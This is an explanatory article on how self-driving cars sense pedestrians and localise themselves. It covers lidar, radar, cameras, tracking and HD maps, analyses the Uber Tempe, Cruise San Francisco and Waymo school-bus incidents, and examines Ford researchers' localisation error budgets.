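# How self-driving cars perceive the road: localisation, pedestrians and cyclists, and the proof of robustness

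## How does a self-driving car work out where it is and what surrounds it?

A self-driving car uses sensors and computers to do the driving in place of a person. It must estimate its own position (localisation), detect what stands or moves around it (perception), forecast what those things will do over the next few seconds (prediction) and choose a path that keeps clear of them (planning). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, began in 2009 as a Google project. Its first commercial service opened in Phoenix in 2018, according to Jacobs in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

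Cars differ in how much of this work they do alone. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts them into six levels. At Level 0, a human does all the sustained driving. At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but a human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Both these levels count as driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without one. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road that a human could drive. A car's level indicates who has to watch the road, but it is a poor guide to how well the car drives.

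Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes both categories under the Robotaxi brand. It reports that the service runs unsupervised in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In a seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver sits in the car and uses FSD (Supervised), which Tesla also sells to private owners. A footnote states that this feature "does not make the vehicle autonomous". A supervised car's good record depends on both the car and its driver, so it doesn't show how the car would perform alone.

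The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which a system's makers intend it to drive. Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin, for example, at first ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, then stopped at 10 p.m. for a time, and has since extended its hours to 11 p.m., according to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The article reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said detecting objects such as cats in low light is still one of the main obstacles to longer night service.

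A vulnerable road user is a person in traffic without a vehicle body to protect them, mainly a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Suppose a man in a dark coat is walking towards a zebra crossing at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the light that the man reflects. Of the car's main sensors, only the camera captures the colour of a traffic light or the lettering on a sign, and it gives the best evidence of whether the shape ahead is a person and which way he is facing. But a single image does not measure distance directly. A child 1.1 metres tall at 50 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 77 metres, so the software has to infer distance from other cues, such as where the feet touch the road or how the view changes as the car moves. A camera also needs outside light and contrast, and a dark coat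 against a dark street offers little of either. Low sun can wash out the image, and raindrops, grime and ice can block the lens. Waymo (2026) says that its newest 17-megapixel camera can recover detail from deep shadow under direct glare, and the company fits cleaning systems to keep the view clear.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. An echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives after about 267 billionths of a second, and multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the distance. Thousands of echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the street. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works equally well by day and night. Waymo claims millimetre precision for it in one post and centimetre-scale accuracy in another, and either is enough to locate a pedestrian. The beams spread apart with distance, so fewer of them hit a distant object. If neighbouring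 beams are a tenth of a degree apart (an illustrative figure), about seven side by side hit a pedestrian half a metre wide at 40 metres, and about two at 150 metres. Rain, snow and spray also scatter the pulses, and very reflective signs can distort the point cloud around them.

Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog, dust and heavy rain far better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because an object moving towards the sensor raises the frequency of the echo. This Doppler shift registers only motion along the line of sight, so a man crossing at right angles in front of the car produces almost the same shift as a lamp post next to him. Radar also traditionally gives a coarse picture, and a human body returns a much weaker echo than a metal car. Waymo's "imaging radar" is meant to give a denser picture. The company also uses microphones, which can pick up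 a siren and its direction before the ambulance comes into view.

Companies have long disagreed about whether a car needs all these sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its sixth-generation equipment, with overlapping views out to 500 metres; the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, as Electrek notes. In February 2026, Waymo announced that cars with the new set were starting to drive without a human. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also combines the three sensor types, according to Jacobs. Tesla instead dropped radar from 2021, a decision covered in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. In July 2025, Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) described the approach behind Robotaxi as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks" that learn from a fleet of millions of cars. Tesla's annual report for that year, *Form 10-K* (2025),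 uses the looser phrase "vision-based technologies".

Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap and that every car it sells can collect training data. Musk has also argued, in a 2025 statement that DonanımHaber cites, that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their readings conflict with those of the cameras. Conflicting readings are a real engineering problem, but removing the other sensors doesn't correct the cameras' errors. If the cameras miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a dark street, the car has no other measurement that could reveal the mistake. Waymo says that its 200 million miles have made the need for several sensors clear, but that claim is too strong, because all those miles come from cars with cameras, lidar and radar and so provide no comparison with a camera-only fleet.

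### From measurement to braking

In the classical design, a chain of separate programs processes the measurements of the man. The first step, sensor fusion, places all the measurements in one coordinate frame fixed to the car. This requires the exact position of each sensor and the exact time of each reading. At 50 km/h, a mismatch of 50 milliseconds between two sensors shifts the man's measured position by 70 centimetres.

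Detection then establishes that something is there, and classification labels it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a pole and so on. One neural network usually does both. For each object, it outputs a box with a position, a size, a heading, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. A high threshold will make the system overlook some real people (misses, or false negatives), while a low one will make it report people who are not there (phantoms, or false positives).

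Precision is the share of the detector's reports that correspond to a real person, and recall is the share of real people it reports. The table uses invented counts for a test set with 100 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Real pedestrians reported | Misses | Phantoms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 90 / 95 = 95% | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 43 | 97 / 140 = 69% | 97 / 100 = 97% |

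With the lower threshold, the detector finds seven more people but adds 38 phantoms. Developers cannot maximise recall alone, because a car that braked hard for every phantom would be very uncomfortable to ride in and could be hit from behind. These counts also treat each image separately. Missing a man in one frame and finding him in the next does little harm, but if the detector misses him for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres in that time. An average over thousands of images may look the same in both cases.

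Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving person. A common method predicts where the man should be by now, compares this with the new measurement, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here K lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the sensor becomes more reliable relative to the prediction. If the tracker predicts that the man is 1.00 metre from the kerb, the sensors measure 0.80 metres and K is 0.6, the new estimate is 0.88 metres. Tracking over several frames matters most for estimating speed. If two position readings a tenth of a second apart each have an independent error of about 10 centimetres, the speed calculated from them is uncertain by about 1.4 metres per second, which is as fast as the man walks. Two frames alone are therefore hardly enough to tell whether he is walking or standing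 still.

Prediction uses the pedestrian's track to estimate the probability of each thing he might do next, say 70 per cent that he waits at the kerb and 30 per cent that he steps out. Planning selects a path and a speed that are acceptable in either case, and control converts these into steering and braking commands. Latency is the time between light reaching the sensor and the car responding. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in each tenth of a second of latency, before it starts to brake. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

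### Where the car is

The car has not needed a map so far, because the man's distance, direction, size and speed are all relative to the car. It could brake for him in any city. A map becomes useful when the significance of something depends on where it is, for example whether the man is about to enter a marked crossing, which of several signals governs the car's lane, or where that lane goes beyond the bend.

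To use a map, the car must work out where it is on it, which it does by combining several imperfect methods. A receiver for GPS or a similar satellite system calculates position from the travel times of radio signals. It is typically accurate to within a few metres, but less so between tall buildings that block or reflect the signals. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. The car can add up these measurements to keep estimating its position in a tunnel, but the errors accumulate. Wheel odometry estimates the distance travelled by counting wheel turns, and becomes inaccurate when a tyre slips. The most precise correction usually comes from map matching, in which the software compares the lane lines, poles and walls in live lidar or camera data with those on the stored map, and adjusts its estimate of the car's position and heading until the two fit. *High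 Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting accuracy at a few centimetres.

Such a high-definition map holds lane boundaries with their type, colour and width, lane centrelines, road markings, signs, poles and the positions of traffic lights. It covers road that sensors cannot see, more than 200 metres ahead and around corners. Wijaya and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts the contents by how quickly they change. Lanes and signals last for days or longer, roadworks and lane closures for hours, and fallen trees and illegally parked vehicles for minutes. Pedestrians and cyclists belong to the fastest layer, which changes within seconds, so only live sensing can locate the man at the crossing.

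The map's slow-changing layers also go out of date. If a lane line has faded since the survey, the car can fail to match its sensor data to the map correctly and misjudge its position, which Wijaya and colleagues warn may even lead to accidents. Specialist survey vehicles are too few and too expensive to revisit every street often, while data from ordinary cars is plentiful but less reliable. Waymo says that it updates its maps continuously and treats them as a "prior", an initial assumption that live sensor data can correct. How much weight the software gives the map matters for pedestrians. Suppose the car takes the kerb's position from the map alone and misjudges its own position by half a metre sideways. Even if it measures the distance to each pedestrian correctly, it may place a man waiting 30 centimetres back from the kerb in the road, or a man who has just stepped into the road on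 the pavement.

### A chain of parts or one network

Each stage of the classical pipeline can lose information. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the predictor and planner can't account for him, however good they are. Engineers also have to decide by hand what each program passes to the next, and a labelled box leaves out details such as a turned head or a half-raised foot. An end-to-end network avoids these hand-built interfaces by using one large model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Training adjusts all parts of the model together.

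Wayve, a British company, has argued for this since 2017. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the original pitch was that engineers should stop splitting driving into hand-built components that rely on high-definition maps, and let one network learn the task. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, also contrasts his company's single network with modular, sensor-heavy rivals. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he adds that such a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. These judgements, which plausibly include how much room to give a man hovering at the kerb, are hard to write down as rules.

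The drawback is that nobody can easily tell why the network chose a path, or whether the man affected the choice. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't start over when that happens.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that sits between the two designs. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning the network has learned and which can carry detail that a labelled box omits. A slower vision-language model, related to the chatbots that can interpret pictures, handles scenes that call for reasoning, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the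 car should turn round. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what others will do and proposes paths. Waymo trains all these parts together, as in an end-to-end network, but a separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

Waymo calls that layer independent, but the 2025 post names the object list as one of the things that make validation possible. If the check relies on that list, it may also miss a pedestrian who is not on it. In the larger dispute, every argument above comes from a company that sells the design it defends, and Understanding AI finds the designs more alike than the rivalry suggests.

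### Why the road is an open environment

Engineers call an environment closed when they can list everything that may occur in it, as they nearly can for an automated metro with platform doors. A street is open, because no list can cover all the objects, behaviour and conditions a car may meet there. Shared electric scooters, for example, spread through cities from about 2017, and a detector trained on earlier images had few examples of them to learn from. A pedestrian may crawl, dance, carry a mattress or direct traffic after a collision. Wet asphalt may mirror headlights, and smoke may drift across a junction.

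Even a finite list of scenes would soon become too long to test. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and a tester who viewed one per second would need more than 300 years to see them all. A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether ten features are enough, or which ones to choose. Waymo acknowledges after its 200 million miles that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and uses simulation to discover some of the rarest before its cars encounter them.

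## What has gone wrong around people on public roads?

The failures that investigators have documented most fully began with fairly ordinary scenes, such as a woman crossing a road or a school bus picking up children. The sensors generally registered the person or the bus, but the software then made errors in using the measurements.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven entirely by Uber's own automated system, while an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a second-by-second record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental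 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 40 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
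|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
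| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software relied on these labels to predict movement. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the "goal" of travelling along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Herzberg's walk across the road showed only in the sequence of her positions, so the software lost the evidence of it each time it relabelled her, and it never predicted a path across the road.

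The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Elsewhere, however, the same report describes some provision for them. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still use the person's measured speed to predict a crossing if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

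At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed Herzberg fully in the car's path. Uber treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because false detections might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake up to those two limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

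The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. About 22 metres remained when it began. Braking then at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h if the full force had come on at once, but only to about 56 km/h if it had built up at the permitted rate. Uber later raised the permitted rate to 20 metres per second cubed, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 37 km/h. Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. The preceding four seconds mattered far more, because the car still had room to stop but the software predicted no conflict.

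The Volvo had its own emergency braking, a driver assistance feature that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the braking might have prevented fewer collisions in reality.

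Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, and the cabin video shows her looking down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Placing her failure above Uber's is defensible, but Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the cabin videos for inattention.

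After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. By Uber's account, that version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence that the changes would prevent other crashes, because the engineers had already studied this one.

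### San Francisco: a misread collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made its worst error after hitting a pedestrian. The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The driver of a Nissan hit her there and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then pulled forward about six metres with her trapped underneath.

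Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to determine the technical causes. Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

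Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, went through Exponent's timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and reached a harsher verdict. He points out that 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that two other road users might collide with each other. It lost track of her shortly after the Nissan struck her, two seconds before the robotaxi did, and from then on classified her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 metres ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent the command half a second later. Even then, it was reacting to an unidentified obstacle in its lane. The two accounts are compatible if Exponent's praise for the tracking applies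 to the period before the Nissan hit her, and Koopman's criticism mostly to the two seconds before the robotaxi did.

After a collision, the software classified the type of impact, which determined whether the car would stay put or pull over. The classification depended partly on where the software had tracked the object just before contact. The car's own body hid much of the woman from the lidar, and the software recorded a side impact, after which the car was meant to pull over. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Koopman calls this a mapping error, and Fox Business calls it a location error. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 12 km/h.

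The car stopped again because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a response to a suspected vehicle fault. Without that, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by then.

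Cruise had intended the manoeuvre to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a further crash. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense for a car with a failed sensor, but it is dangerous when there may be a person under the wheels. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The recall notice, quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, concerns cars that might pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of them.

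California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over and the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with officials and filed the results with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of them, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

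### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's robotaxis often stopped and then drove on. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of one driving around a stopped bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

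By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped and whether it planned a recall. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

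Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. The cars' planning software has a rule against obstructing "priority vehicles" such as buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. The rule was older than the update, but by Waymo's account it had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed.

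Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the correction, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

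The car appears to have committed the same violation for a different reason. The recall dealt with a car that moved because it calculated that it was obstructing someone, whereas this one moved after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained the agent's reply in its preliminary account. Remote assistance is supposed to help with scenes that the software cannot interpret, but here it led the car to abandon a correct stop. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

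In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

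### Vallejo: a death with driver assistance reportedly engaged

In each of these cases an automated driving system was in control, although Uber's was a prototype under human supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), by contrast, is only driver assistance. Yet the driver of a Tesla that killed a 71-year-old man in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026 told police that the car had been in "full self-driving autonomous mode". The Los Angeles Times also called the car self-driving in its headline, *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*.

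According to the California Highway Patrol's preliminary review of the car's dashboard video, the Tesla was travelling at about 113 km/h in the second lane of Interstate 80 at about 2:35 a.m. The man walked onto the motorway from the right shoulder and stepped into its path. The car braked and veered left, but its right front corner hit him. A second vehicle appears to have struck him as he lay in the road.

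The police have relayed the driver's statement about the driving mode but have not confirmed it. They have also not established whether the software or the driver braked and steered, or how far away the man was when he first became visible. That distance matters because a car at that speed needs about 70 metres to stop, even braking at the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed, plus the distance it covers before the brakes come on. Without the car's data, the crash can't be counted as a failure of Full Self-Driving or as evidence that the feature reacted as well as it could.

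### From single cases to rates

Detailed records let investigators work out how a crash happened, but the company involved usually holds them. Koopman had to work from a redacted version of Exponent's report, which hides details such as the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Smith (2024), a commentary by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about General Motors' own.

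Some cases are also more likely to become public than others. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while a near miss with a pedestrian on an empty street may leave no record outside the company. The NTSB investigates only a few events, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two ongoing cases, the Austin bus incident of 12 January and a collision with a child in Santa Monica later that month. Counting such cases therefore gives a poor idea of how often each kind of failure occurs.

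Calculating a rate also requires knowing how often the dangerous situation arose. Nineteen violations in Austin would be alarming if Waymo's cars had met 200 stopped school buses, and much less so if they had met 20,000. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, but the relevant number is how many times somebody crossed in front of them away from a crosswalk. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the crash site on one day in June 2018, when a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. That count does not show how many people met a test car.

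Uber's earlier crash record had given little warning of the fault. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

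## How precisely must the car know its position, and can it tell when it is wrong?

Better localisation would not have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, because Uber's sensors measured her distance and direction relative to the car. It might have mattered in San Francisco, where the Cruise robotaxi pulled forward after the impact partly because its software failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

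How accurately a car needs to know its position depends on what it uses the position for. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues, then at Ford, calculated how large a localisation error counts as a failure, and how rarely such failures may occur, if a car with an ADS is to stay in its lane.

### A budget for failures

Reid and colleagues start from the safety record of American commercial aviation, which averaged 2.5 deaths per 10 billion miles between 2010 and 2015, and set the same target for cars. A fatal car crash kills 1.09 people on average, so the target, rounded down, is 2 fatal crashes per 10 billion miles, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile.

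The team assumes one fatal crash for every hundred failures, where a failure may be a minor crash or an unintended departure from the lane. The whole car may then fail 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per mile, or twice in 100 million miles. Half of this is allotted to the car's mechanical and electrical parts, which leaves the driving system one failure per 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile). Localisation is allowed a tenth of that, one failure per billion miles (10⁻⁹ per mile), because planning and control use its output, so its failures add to their own.

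Engineers more often state failure rates per hour than per mile. A car that fails 10⁻⁹ times per mile fails 10⁻⁸ times per hour at 10 mph, and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour at 85 mph, the highest American speed limit. Reid and colleagues use a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour throughout, which matches the strictest level in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. At 85 mph, this limit is 8.5 times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per mile.

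Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Reid and colleagues describe their target as a hundredfold improvement, but the US road death rate in 2016 was 1.18 per 100 million miles, only about 47 times the aviation rate. They also estimate that vehicle parts have historically caused 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. That is nearly twice the allowance for the entire car, so even a perfect driving system would miss the target with such parts. They regard this gap as small enough to close.

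The assumption of one fatal crash per hundred failures looks cautious on average, since about one in 172 crashes in the police records between 1990 and 2015 was fatal, and many minor crashes never reach those records. But the average includes many scrapes between cars, and a failure that takes a car onto a busy pavement is probably far more likely to kill. If one in ten such failures were fatal, the same target would allow only one localisation failure in 10 billion miles. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of positioning methods, recommends deriving the permitted risk from a hazard analysis that considers each dangerous outcome and its probability. A street full of pedestrians could then have a stricter limit than a motorway.

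Reid and colleagues also repeat a disputed NHTSA estimate that driver error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The survey behind it assigned each crash one "critical reason", typically the last failure in the chain of events. If a driver fails to stop for someone on an unlit crossing, the survey may record only the driver's mistake and not the missing street lamp. The figure therefore cannot show how many crashes automation would prevent. Even at face value, it doesn't support a hundredfold gain. The survey attributes 2 per cent of crashes each to vehicle faults, the environment and unknown causes, so cutting the driver's share from 94 to 2 per cent would leave 8 per cent of today's crashes, a twelvefold improvement. These objections don't affect the target itself, because it comes from aviation.

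The 94 per cent figure matters more in a follow-up on driver assistance, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* by Reid, Neish and Manning (2022). They use it to estimate that human drivers fail 1.6 times per million miles. They assume that an assistance feature fails equally often, and that the driver overlooks 40 per cent of its failures and corrects the rest. Localisation is again allowed a tenth of the failures, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, which they convert at 10 mph to roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour. This limit is a hundred times looser than the hourly limit for an ADS, and is defensible only while someone watches the road.

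### From lane width to centimetres

An American freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide, and the largest passenger vehicle in the design standards is 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. On a straight road, it has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. A bend reduces this margin, because a rectangular car cuts across the curve. In a lane of width w whose centreline has radius r, a box of length y fits only if its width does not exceed

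x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

Suppose a local street has lanes 3.0 metres wide and a bend with a radius of 20 metres. On a straight stretch, a car 2.1 metres wide has a margin of 0.45 metres on each side. If the software must allow for equal errors forwards and sideways, the largest box that fits around the bend is about 6.46 metres long and 2.76 metres wide, which leaves (2.76 − 2.1) / 2 = 0.33 metres on each side. A car that points slightly askew takes up more of the lane, so allowing for an orientation error of half a degree reduces the margin by another 4 centimetres, to 0.29 metres. On freeways, where bends are gentler, the same calculation gives 0.72 metres before allowing for orientation error and 0.57 metres after.

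| Error | Freeway: bound | Freeway: 95% accuracy | Local street: bound | Local street: 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Forwards or backwards | 1.40 m | 0.48 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Heading | 1.5° | 0.51° | 0.5° | 0.17° |

These figures are for the largest passenger vehicles. A mid-size car on a local street can tolerate a position error of 0.44 metres. But Reid and colleagues treat the narrowest residential lanes, which are 2.7 metres wide, as exceptional and leave them out. In those lanes, the largest vehicle has only 0.30 metres to spare on a straight road, before any allowance for bends or heading.

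Other forms of transport have similar permitted failure rates, but they allow larger position errors. An aircraft landing on instruments may have a vertical error of up to 5 metres, and a train's position must be accurate to within 2.5 metres to show which of two parallel tracks it is on.

### Why good everyday accuracy is not enough

Nobody can observe a one-in-100-million error in a day of test driving, so engineers measure ordinary accuracy and extrapolate. The 95% columns in the table are calculated on the assumption that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In a Gaussian, one error in 100 million lies more than 5.73 standard deviations from zero. For that point to fall at 0.29 metres, one standard deviation must be 0.29 / 5.73 = 0.051 metres. Since 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations, the car must be accurate to 0.10 metres 95% of the time.

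This conversion treats a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour as though it were a proportion of position estimates. Reid and colleagues want about 200 estimates per second, or 720,000 per hour. If each had an independent 10⁻⁸ chance of exceeding the bound, one would do so every 139 hours on average. Successive errors are closely related, so the true rate would be lower, though not necessarily as low as 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the errors are Gaussian, the discrepancy hardly matters, because the tails fall so steeply that improving the 95% accuracy from 10 to about 7 centimetres would bring the rate down to 10⁻⁸ per hour even if all 720,000 estimates were independent.

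In practice, large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Small errors mostly come from many minor disturbances adding up, which tends to produce a bell curve, but large ones have separate causes, such as a satellite signal reflecting off a building or the software matching a lamp post to the wrong one on the map. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 centimetres for 99.9 per cent of the time and 50 centimetres for the remaining 0.1 per cent. The 95% accuracy is still 10 centimetres, and the results of a short test would look excellent. But the error exceeds 0.29 metres about once in 1,800 estimates, whereas the Gaussian calculation predicts less than once in 100 million.

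Adding sensors removes many of these large errors. *Satellite Navigation For The Age of Autonomy* (Reid, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites test drives by the Chinese company Baidu. Lidar alone met the limits for city driving 95 per cent of the time. Adding inertial sensors raised this to 99.99 per cent, and adding precise satellite positioning as well raised it to 100 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, one estimate in 10,000 still misses the limits, and a perfect result on a limited set of drives cannot show that misses are as rare as one in 100 million. The paper comes from Xona Space Systems, which was proposing a new satellite navigation service.

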